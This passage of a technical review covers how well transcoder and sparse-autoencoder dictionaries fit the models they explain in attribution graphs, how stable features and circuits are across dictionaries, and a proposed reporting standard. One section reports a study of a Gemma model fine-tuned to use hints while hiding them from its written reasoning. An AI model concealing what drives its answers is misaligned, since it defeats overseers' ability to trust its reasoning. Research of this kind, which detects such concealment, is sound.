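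If no existing feature responds to a pattern that was rare in the transcoder's training data, the MLP's output goes into an error node, just as it does when a sparsity limit keeps a feature inactive, and a reader can see that something is missing. But the rare pattern may resemble a familiar one closely enough to activate the familiar pattern's feature. If that feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the MLP's output, it can account for $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the output's squared length. The graph then has a small error node and a feature with a plausible label, but the label describes the familiar pattern and not the one in the prompt. The feature still improves the graph's replacement and completeness scores.

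### A request in scrambled spelling

In one clear example of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for a macro that searches for passwords, written with misspellings and random capitals, such as "SEaRChEs" and "pASWORdS". The model refused, and refusal-related features were active where its answer began. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

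They consider this unsurprising, because the prompt is so unlike typical text. The refusal suggests that the model still recognised the request's purpose, so the graph probably lacks the most interesting part of the computation. Tracing the same request in normal spelling would show how much of the error comes from the scrambling.

### A transcoder that memorises a repeated input

Ill-fitting features are harder to study because we rarely know which features a model should have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, avoided this problem with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two neurons per input do this exactly:

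$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input in the training data was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder with a tanh sparsity penalty recovered these neurons almost perfectly.

Olah then replaced about 5% of the training examples with one repeated point, $\mathbf{p}$, whose first three inputs are 1 and whose other inputs are 0. The network does nothing special with $\mathbf{p}$, but the transcoder learned a feature that fires on it and writes it out again:

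$$\mathbf{p}\;\text{ReLU}\left(\kappa\,\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{x} - b\right),$$

where $\kappa$ and $b$ are constants. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The ordinary features for the first three inputs also rotated so that they no longer fired on $\mathbf{p}$.

We can see why this is a problem by writing a simplified version by hand, with only three inputs:

$$f_0 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2), \qquad f_1 = \text{ReLU}\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3\right),$$

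with $f_2$ and $f_3$ defined like $f_1$ for the other two inputs. The feature $f_0$ writes to all three outputs, and each of the others writes to one. Three more features handle negative inputs as before. At $\mathbf{p}$, only $f_0$ is active, and the output is exactly right. The correct solution needs three active features there.

Memorising $\mathbf{p}$ removes the penalty for two features, which lowers the loss on $\mathbf{p}$ by about $2\lambda$. If $\mathbf{p}$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, this lowers the average loss by $2\lambda r$. But the rotated features make errors on other inputs. For example, $f_1$ wrongly fires when $x_2$ is negative and the others are zero. Memorising $\mathbf{p}$ therefore lowers the overall loss only if $2\lambda r$ is larger than the average loss these errors add. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines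 whether datapoint features form.

A graph for $\mathbf{p}$ would have no error, but it would show $x_2$ contributing to the first output, which in the real network depends only on $x_1$. When $x_2$ is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the correct output is (1, 0.5, 1), but the hand-written transcoder gives (0.75, 0.5, 0.75).

Real training text also contains repeated passages, such as the MIT licence and website boilerplate. A datapoint feature for such a passage could be correct, because the language model may have memorised it too, but the feature alone doesn't show whether it did. Olah describes his note as very preliminary. It demonstrates that a transcoder can memorise data the model hasn't memorised, but it doesn't show that this is common in language models.

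### Jacobian matching

The two solutions give the same output at $\mathbf{p}$ but respond differently to small changes in the input. In the real network, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian at $\mathbf{p}$ is the identity matrix. In the hand-written transcoder, $f_0$ links every input to every output, so the Jacobian is a matrix of ones.

Olah's proposed remedy is to add this difference to the training loss:

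$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, which is 6 in the example. Calculating whole Jacobians for a large model would be too expensive, but the penalty can be estimated by comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to a change in a random direction. In the absolute-value network, the extra penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three repeated inputs stayed slightly rotated.

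A transcoder could keep this penalty low by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. Such features are barely active, so they add little to a sparsity penalty based on activation size, but they have a large effect on the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages such features because it penalizes even weak activity more heavily.

Matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will include weak responses related to those other things, even when only the one concept is present. A transcoder that copied these responses would reproduce interference along with the mechanism.

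The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still lists Jacobian matching as a proposed solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 in Gemma transcoders, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But matching Jacobians on the training text would not guarantee that they match on a very different prompt.

### How much the dataset changes the features

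A collection of 73 SAEs for GPT-2 Small allows a rough comparison of the dataset's effect with the effects of other training choices. The table shows how many features in one SAE have a decoder vector that closely matches one in another SAE. Except where noted, both SAEs were trained on OpenWebText, a dataset of web pages, and had 12,288 features with 16 active per token.

| What differed | Features with a match |
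|---|---|
| Random seed | 55% |
| 16 or 32 active features | 55% |
| 16 or 64 active features | 43% |
| Width of 12,288 or 6,144 | 39% of the wider SAE, 73% of the narrower |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

The Pile and RedPajama are both broad mixtures of text, while TinyStories contains simple children's stories. Even SAEs trained on the two broad mixtures overlapped less than SAEs that differed only in seed. The SAEs trained on different datasets appear to have had the same seed, so the difference in text must account for most of the change. But some change would happen even with text from the same source. In one run, only about 70% of features matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens.

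The SAEs still reconstructed activations from one another's datasets reasonably well. Two dictionaries trained on different text could therefore have similar reconstruction error on a prompt but produce different nodes in its graph. The experiments used one small model and did not include attribution graphs.

### Training on the model's own text

If unfamiliar text leads to unreliable features, text written by the model itself might lead to better ones. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaithfulSAE* by having models generate text from only a start-of-text marker. They trained TopK SAEs on this text, using two seeds for each dataset, and counted the features whose decoder vectors matched across seeds with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

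They first compared self-written text with three instruction datasets, which contain tasks and answers, on Pythia models that had no instruction training. For Pythia 2.8B, the two seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on self-written text, 22% when trained on either of two instruction datasets, and 13% when trained on the third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN was clearly lower, at 61% compared with about 71% for the rest.

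Which model generated the training text also mattered. When the SAEs for the 2.8B model were trained on text generated by the 1.4B model, the overlap fell from 29% to 23%, even though both models had been trained on the same corpus.

Across five other models, however, the Pile gave higher overlap than self-written text for all five, and FineWeb, another web dataset, did so for four. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. The self-written text may also have been too narrow, since its first words covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary for Gemma 2B.

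They also measured the share of fake features, which is more directly relevant to ill-fitting features. They call a feature fake if it fires on more than 10% of random token sequences, which contain no meaningful pattern. Training on self-written text led to a lower share of fake features than training on web text in five of seven models. A fake feature would probably also fire on scrambled or otherwise unusual prompts, and it could make a graph look more complete than it is. But the researchers did not examine what these features represent or test instruction-tuned models.

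### Moving a dictionary to a chat model

A dictionary may also be used on a different model from the one it was trained on. Many public dictionaries are trained on the activations of base models, which have learned only to continue text, while most people use chat models, which developers have trained further. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether an SAE trained on one works on the other. For a middle layer of Mistral-7B and of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, they compared an SAE trained on the base model with one trained on the chat model, both using text from the Pile.

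On the chat version of Mistral, replacing the activations with the base SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 0.10, almost as good a result as the 0.08 for an SAE made for the chat model. But the base SAE left 39% of the variance unexplained instead of 31%, and it used 126 active features per token instead of 101. In an attribution graph, a similar mismatch would mean more error and more nodes, even though the output hardly changed.

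These figures exclude the unusually large activations, which were fewer than 1% of the total and which the transferred SAEs reconstructed very badly. These activations were mostly on start-of-text markers and line breaks. Such tokens occur in almost every chat prompt, so a graph may have to include their activations even if an average can leave them out.

The transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. Both Mistral SAEs did worse on instructions and the chat model's replies than on the Pile, which shows that training an SAE on the right model does not make up for training it on the wrong text.

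Fixing the mismatch can take little extra training. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of Mistral chat activations made it about as accurate as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, including on the unusually large activations. McDougall and colleagues took a similar approach for Gemma Scope 2. They started each chat dictionary from the base one and continued training on the chat model's own replies to prompts from two public collections. This makes features easier to compare between the base and chat models, but some similarities may remain only because of the shared starting point.

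### Using the mismatch to find what training changed

If a dictionary describes the original model well, its failures on a fine-tuned version might show what fine-tuning changed. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tested this on a Gemma 3 1B chat model they had trained to use hints in multiple-choice questions without disclosing it. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its written reasoning never mentioned the hints.

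They then applied Gemma Scope 2 CLTs made for the original model to the fine-tuned model. Reconstruction got worse mainly in layers 20 to 23. They interpret these layers as the location of new computation. Two features, in layers 12 and 15, fired on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model and never in the original.

The location is not certain, because a CLT can also fail at a layer whose MLP has not changed if that layer now receives unfamiliar input from earlier layers. The two new features may also fit the changed model poorly. Their old labels describe what activated them in the original model, and something else may activate them now.

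Singhal and Kumar found that reconstruction failures followed nearly the same pattern whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof of a general mechanism for hiding hints. However, they also report that the hint-specific signal was about ten times smaller than the total change, and that the CLTs could not separate reading a hint from harmless changes in format, so the method is better at detecting that a model has changed than at explaining how. The format changes would be present with both kinds of hint and could produce a high correlation on their own.

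### Learning only the difference

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, train a dictionary on the change itself. They keep the base model's MLP and add a small transcoder $T$ beside it:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x}).$$

The target is a reasoning model, trained to write long chains of thought before answering. $T$ only has to describe what that training changed, so it needs 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries.

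Hu and colleagues trained adapters for two models on transcripts from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. One of the two was QwQ-32B itself, so the text was its own, and the adapters came close to its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. The other, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned from a different model's transcripts, and its densest adapter's top prediction differed from the target's on 9.2% of tokens. When the researchers trained the full MLPs for the same purpose, without any sparsity, the top prediction still differed on 8.5% of tokens. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to come from the text rather than the adapter's design.

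An attribution graph built with the 7B adapter traces why the model writes "Wait" after correctly working out that a sum is 70. Features that promote hesitation words receive input from features that fire only on the prompt's formatting, and the answer "70" makes no meaningful contribution. A dictionary trained on plain web text would probably have no features for this formatting, so it might miss that part of the circuit.

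In a test of the circuit, removing about 5,600 such features, or 2.5% of the adapter, made the word "wait" about a tenth as common and responses roughly half as long. The graph does not explain the base model's MLPs, so it cannot rule out that they check the answer. It supports the narrower conclusion that the changes from reasoning training do not carry out the check.

### Adding images to the training data

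When a model accepts images, a transcoder trained only on text has had no image tokens in its training data. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions. Gemma 3 4B turns each image into 256 tokens, and the text passages were long, so images supplied only about one token in six.

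These transcoders left less variance unexplained at every layer than transcoders trained only on text, especially in the middle of the model. But the researchers tested each version on the kind of data it was trained on, so the result could mean that image tokens are easier to reconstruct. We also can't infer from it how badly a text-only transcoder would do on images. Testing both versions on the same images would answer that.

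Even with the mixture, Yang and colleagues often found many near-duplicate visual features in one graph. They suspect that the model spreads visual features over several layers, and per-layer transcoders cannot merge them.

They also found that the examples used to label features matter. For a graph about a sea otter, looking at how the features responded to 30 more sea otter pictures made their roles much clearer. The features did not change, so a confusing node may sometimes need better examples instead of a new dictionary.

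In another test, they replaced the active Mars features in one graph with Earth features, and the output changed to match. They ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the result shows that this replacement model uses these features as the graph suggests. The same test on the original model would be stronger evidence.

### Checks before trusting a graph

A researcher can check for some kinds of mismatch without drawing a graph. If the dictionary comes from a base model and the traced model is a fine-tuned version, the simplest check is to run the prompt through both models and compare their residual streams. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that the similarity of the activations closely tracked how well SAEs transferred to versions of Gemma and Mistral trained for coding and mathematics.

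The next step is to measure the unexplained share of each MLP output at every token and compare it with the share on ordinary text. An average over the prompt can hide large errors at a few tokens. If 17 tokens have an unexplained share of 20% and three have 90%, the average is only about 31%, but those three tokens may be the ones that matter.

Another useful check is to run the replacement model without error nodes and see whether it predicts the same next token as the original model. Mao and colleagues also measured the divergence between the two models' probabilities, which can reveal changes too small to alter the top prediction. This check and the previous one are both needed because reconstruction accuracy does not always match the accuracy of whole-model predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Gemma 3 transcoders give higher divergence than Llama or Qwen transcoders with a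 similar number of active features, partly because Gemma 3 has an extra normalization step. Divergence is therefore best compared with its value on ordinary prompts for the same model, rather than with a fixed cutoff.

Ill-fitting features can pass all of these checks. A researcher can look for them by comparing the prompt with the text that normally activates each important feature. If the prompt looks nothing like those examples, the feature's label may not apply. Tracing a more ordinary version of the prompt can also help. If a scrambled request and its normal version lead to the same later features, the normal version's graph may suggest what the error nodes in the scrambled version's graph contain, although the model could reach those features through different computations.

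Olah's comparison of responses to random changes can also test a transcoder on a single prompt, without retraining. The researcher makes small changes to an MLP's input in several random directions and checks whether the transcoder's output changes in the same way as the MLP's. Larger changes to particular inputs are also useful, since a transcoder can match the model for small changes but diverge for larger ones.

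## Whether conclusions survive a change of dictionary

Two attribution graphs can share few features or edges and still lead a reader to the same account of what the model did. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to trace one behaviour in one model with several dictionaries and compare the accounts. Most published replications come close to this but also change something other than the dictionary.

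### "Greater than" in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small can continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible end year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this ability to neurons that together suppress end years before the start year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a similar analysis of the same model, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of the neurons. The CLT had about 590,000 features, with 79 active per token.

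The researchers drew one graph, for the start year 1711, and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely next tokens. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years. For each feature, they made a heatmap of how much it promoted each possible end year for each start year. If a feature compares the two years, the boundary between suppressed and promoted end years should move with the start year.

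The results broadly matched the earlier work. The most influential features were mostly in late layers, promoted larger numbers, and fired just before the larger number in ordinary text. One responded to a later date written in Roman numerals.

The details matched less well. The top feature for the end year 18 hardly depended on the start year and always favoured end years above 60, so it promoted 62 even when the start year was 1790. Other features were very narrow, including one that had an effect only for start years from 06 to 14 and another only for 11. A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found features without clear counterparts among the neurons, including one that promoted even end years after odd start years and one that promoted multiples of five.

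The conclusion that late MLP layers promote later years survived the change from neurons to CLT features, but the conclusion that single units compare the two years mostly did not. The narrow features could still make the comparison together, if each start year activates a different set of them and each set promotes the correct end years. Adding up the heatmaps of all the features would test this.

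The number of prompts may also explain some of the difference. Hanna, Liu and Variengien selected neurons by their behaviour over many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, so a feature specific to 1711 could more easily rank highly.

### What other replications changed

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that several groups have built their own tools for attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. However, the original graphs described Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the replications used smaller open models. Agreement between the original and replicated findings suggests that different models solve a problem in similar ways and that the method can detect this, but either the model or the dictionary could cause a disagreement.

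| Comparison | Model | What else changed | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT features and neurons for "greater than" | Same | Type of unit, prompts used for selection | Roles of single units |
| Graphs of open models and of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Different | Dictionary | Broad mechanisms |
| CLTs and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Same | Nothing but the dictionary | Reconstruction and graph scores |
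| CLT and PLT graphs of the MIT licence | Same | Nothing but the dictionary | Conclusions |

Only the MIT licence comparison changed the dictionary alone and compared the resulting conclusions, which were opposite. Because it covers a single text, it shows that a conclusion can change with the dictionary, but not how often this happens.

### Consensus between pruned graphs

Researchers can also keep only what several graphs have in common. Parekh proposes this for attribution graphs and names both pruning thresholds and the choice of dictionary as sources of uncertainty, but the experiments vary only the pruning. Each experiment starts with one graph from one CLT, for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B, and Parekh leaves combining several transcoders to future work.

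Pruning the graph at $B$ different settings gives $B$ sets of edges, $E^{(1)}$ to $E^{(B)}$. The stability of an edge $e$ is the share of these sets that contain it:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\left[e \in E^{(b)}\right].$$

The consensus graph $C_\tau$ keeps every edge with $s(e) \ge \tau$. At $\tau = 1$, an edge must survive every setting. To measure the cost of stricter agreement, Parekh calculates the total influence that reaches the output through the remaining edges and divides it by the total for the full graph. With 25 settings, the results for one prompt were:

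| Required agreement | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of settings | 8,178 | 0.90 |
| 50% of settings | 1,588 | 0.82 |
| All settings | 180 | 0.72 |

Raising the agreement threshold from 20% to unanimity removes 98% of the edges but lowers the retained influence by only a fifth. The retained influence makes the consensus graph look better than it is, because the calculation rescales each node's remaining inputs to total 100%. If a node receives 50%, 30% and 20% of its input from three sources and only the largest edge survives, that edge counts as 100%.

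In an experiment with three settings, the consensus graph had 625 edges and a retained influence of 0.78, but those edges carried only 47% of the influence when Parekh added it up edge by edge. Another 6,214 edges, which survived in only one or two of the settings, carried 45%. Parekh recommends reporting such edges as possible alternative pathways instead of discarding them as noise.

The consensus of those three settings was also just the graph that ordinary pruning gives at the strictest setting, because each stricter setting kept a subset of the edges that the looser ones kept. The 25 settings varied the node and edge thresholds separately, so agreement between them means more.

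Parekh also tested the consensus on the original model by setting a random half of the residual-stream vectors, across layers and tokens, to zero and then restoring the correct vectors at the positions of consensus nodes. This raised the logit of the right answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for similar positions outside the consensus, and restoring the consensus positions worked better on 17 of 20 prompts. When Parekh instead replaced the vectors with ones from another prompt, the consensus positions did better on only 13 of 20, which could easily happen by chance. Restoring a whole vector restores everything the model represents there, so even the stronger result is evidence about locations, not particular features.

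The same rule would be harder to apply across dictionaries. By the earlier rough estimate, about 9% of edges would reappear intact in a second dictionary and fewer than 1% in both a second and a third, so requiring unanimous agreement would leave almost no edges. The rule would need to compare groups of features, or first translate the edges between dictionaries, as Li's transfer theorem allows.

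### One dictionary from many training runs

Researchers can also combine dictionaries before drawing a graph, rather than combining finished graphs. Gerasimov and colleagues combined dictionaries from their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2. They pooled the features of several runs, skipping any feature whose cosine similarity to one already in the pool was at least 0.7. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recurred most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

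The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Its features were slightly easier to interpret (an average score of 0.85 versus 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing concepts from a model. An SAE built from the least recurrent features did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

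A graph from a pooled dictionary would contain more nodes that also appear in other runs. But selecting features for the pool could remove the word-fragment features that a circuit for acronyms needs. Pooling transcoders would require matching encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the features instead of selecting some. Their simplest method averages the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. This is equivalent to putting all their features into one large dictionary and dividing each activation by the number of SAEs. In a second method, called boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. They compared both with a single SAE of the same total width on Gemma 2 2B:

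| Dictionary | Variance explained | Average best cosine with a feature from another run |
|---|---|---|
| One wide SAE | 94.8% | 0.27 |
| Eight SAEs, averaged | 97.4% | 0.63 |
| Eight SAEs, boosted | 99.5% | 0.58 |

The last column exaggerates the advantage of averaging. Gadgil and colleagues repeated each method five times and scored every feature by its best match in any of the other four repetitions. A feature from an averaged ensemble was therefore compared with features from 32 separately trained SAEs, while a feature from a wide SAE was compared with features from only four. A match in one run out of 32 is much weaker evidence of reproducibility than a match in most runs.

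Averaging would also make an attribution graph harder to read. If all eight dictionaries contained the same feature, one edge of 2.0 would become eight edges of 0.25, and pruning might remove several of them. Gadgil and colleagues found a similar problem when they ablated 20 features to remove gender information from a profession classifier. The averaged ensemble did worse than the wide SAE, probably because copies of the ablated features remained. Boosting did better, but its later features describe the errors of earlier SAEs, so their meaning depends on what those SAEs happened to miss.

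### Features in a fixed order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka idea so that matching features should appear in the same order in every run. Every feature marks its own dictionary size. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\ell} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ features and $p(\ell)$ is the weight of that size. Because feature 1 contributes to every reconstruction and the last feature to only one, training puts the most useful features first.

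Their theorem states that this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency if the data consist of exact sparse combinations with only one possible decomposition. Real activations don't meet these conditions. The order also depends on how strongly features activate. If one feature has strength 1 on 10% of inputs and a perpendicular feature has strength 3 on 5%, putting the rarer feature first removes an average squared error of 0.45, while putting the more common one first removes 0.10.

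Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma 2 2B from different seeds. The rank correlation between the positions of matched features approached 0.8, clearly better than for Matryoshka SAEs. Even so, the root mean square distance between matched features was about 750 places, too far to identify a graph node by its position alone. The early features were more stable than in some Matryoshka SAEs, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower.

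### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

Dictionaries can agree because they all make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of this from artificial data with 100 known features. The table shows average cosine similarities after one-to-one matching:

| SAE | Between two runs | With the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

If two runs made unrelated errors, the similarity between them should be roughly the product of their similarities to the truth. For the ordered SAEs, this product is $0.81^2$, or 0.66, which matches the observed value. For the ordinary SAEs, it is only $0.48^2$, or 0.23. Differences in accuracy between features could raise that figure, but not above 0.48 if the errors were unrelated, apart from chance matches. The ordinary SAEs resembled one another more than they resembled the true features, so they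 must have shared some errors.

Shared starting values can create false agreement between dictionaries. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs for Pythia-70M on two different datasets but from the same seed, the order of the features agreed almost perfectly. Much of this agreement came from late features that training had hardly changed. Neuron initialization could create false agreement in the same way.

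Using different seeds does not remove biases that come from the training objective. Lindsey and colleagues describe a possible example involving arithmetic. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. The transcoder loss rewards accurate reconstruction but not the preservation of geometric structure, so many dictionaries could all show a lookup table even if the model uses a helix.

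Few SAE features recurred in the control experiment with a randomly initialized GPT-2, which rules out SAE training producing agreement regardless of the model. The experiment cannot rule out a bias such as absorption, which appears only when a trained model contains related concepts. Detecting such a bias requires a comparison with something that doesn't depend on a sparse dictionary, such as neurons, a probe or an intervention on the model.

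### Circuit discovery without dictionaries

Circuits found without a dictionary are not stable either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* studies circuits whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, and whose edges connect them. An edge's effect is the change in the model's output when the signal along that edge is replaced with the signal from an altered prompt. The researchers calculated these effects exactly for one task in GPT-2. Across prompts of the same type, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean.

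Exact calculation is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. In one common method, EAP-IG, they average the gradient over several steps between the original prompt and the altered one. The study tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

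| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Changing the method could have larger effects. On the "greater than" task in the instruction-trained Llama model, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts. An overlap of 0.071 on another task is weaker evidence, because the circuits there differed from the model on about 70% of prompts and so explained little of its behaviour.

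Some of the disagreement between attribution graphs may therefore come from the difficulty of reducing a large network to a small circuit, rather than from transcoders in particular. But the two kinds of instability are not directly comparable, because an attribution graph describes a single prompt. Averaging over prompts becomes a problem only when someone uses the graph to make a general claim.

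Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that only requires copying, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the copied tokens were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but edges found for one frequency group also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

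To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The tests found the difference in the six models where ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. The researchers also show that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, can create false agreement. Doing so could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

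Their experiments did not examine features inside components, but researchers could apply the same test to dictionaries. If two dictionaries give different graphs but their important feature groups describe the same mechanism, changing either group should have the same effect on the model.

### A reporting standard for one circuit

The "greater than" task is a good test case for a reporting standard, because GPT-2 Small takes little compute to study and the neuron results provide an outside check. Suppose a researcher draws a CLT graph and claims that the last four MLP layers promote particular end years based on the start year. Before looking at other dictionaries, the researcher should write down a rival claim, such as that these layers favour large numbers whatever the start year.

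The researcher then trains more dictionaries, changing one choice at a time:

| Choice | Dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Seed and data order | Three CLTs with the same settings |
| Width | One with half as many features, one with twice as many |
| Active features per token | One with about 40, one with about 160 |
| Architecture | One set of PLTs |
| Training text | One CLT trained on a different dataset |

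That makes nine dictionaries, counting the original as one of the three seeds. All should start from independent random values. The differences between the three seeds serve as a baseline, so a change of width or architecture matters only if it alters the graph more than a new seed does. The researcher should use the same prompts throughout and prune every graph to about the same number of nodes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs are best when the dictionary has 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants to keep after pruning, so the sparsest dictionary may be at a disadvantage.

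For individual features, the report should give the share of the graph's influence that runs through features with a close counterpart in each of the other dictionaries. A cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for both encoder and decoder vectors would be a reasonable requirement. If a counterpart exists but is inactive, the report should include how far below its activation threshold it is.

To compare groups of features, the researcher uses the same written rule for every dictionary to put the features that detect the start year into one supernode and the late features that promote end years into another. The researcher then reports the share of the late group's input that comes from the start-year group and the share that comes from error nodes. A path that exists in the PLT graph but not in the CLT graphs needs a separate entry, because either merging or skipped steps can remove it.

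Testing the conclusion requires a number that separates it from the rival claim. Let $G(s, e)$ be the total amount that active features at the last token add directly to the logits for end years in range $e$, averaged over that range, when the start year is $s$. If the start year changes from 1720 to 1760, end years from 21 to 60 should lose support relative to later ones:

$$D = \big[G(20,\,21\text{–}60) - G(20,\,61\text{–}99)\big] - \big[G(60,\,21\text{–}60) - G(60,\,61\text{–}99)\big].$$

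A fixed preference for large numbers gives $D = 0$, while a comparison with the start year gives a positive value. Narrow features that respond to different start years can also give a positive value together, even if none of them computes the comparison alone. The sum must exclude error nodes, because features and error nodes together give the same total in every dictionary. The researcher should also calculate $D$ for the neurons and for several pairs of start years.

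*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends resampling the prompts and reporting how much the results vary. The researcher could replace "war" with each of 20 nouns, resample the resulting prompts many times, and give a range for each number.

The main intervention should not involve any dictionary. The researcher runs GPT-2 on a prompt with the start year 1720 but replaces the outputs of the last four MLPs at the final token with those from the matching 1760 prompt. If the claim is right, probability should move from end years 21–60 to later ones. If these layers only favour large numbers, the probability should hardly move. As a control, the researcher makes the same replacement with outputs from a 1720 prompt with a different noun.

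The researcher can then repeat the replacement once for each dictionary, using only the part of the change that the dictionary's late features account for. If the full replacement moves 40 percentage points of probability and one dictionary's part moves 30, that dictionary captures about three quarters of the effect. Another dictionary might capture only a quarter, even if it has a higher replacement score.

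Suppose $D$ is positive for all nine dictionaries and the neurons, and the full replacement has the predicted effect, but only a third of the influence runs through features with close counterparts. The researcher could then report that the late MLPs use the start year, but should describe the individual features as one dictionary's way of dividing up that computation. If $D$ were positive only for the CLTs, the researcher would have to present the claim as a hypothesis, even if all three seeds agreed.
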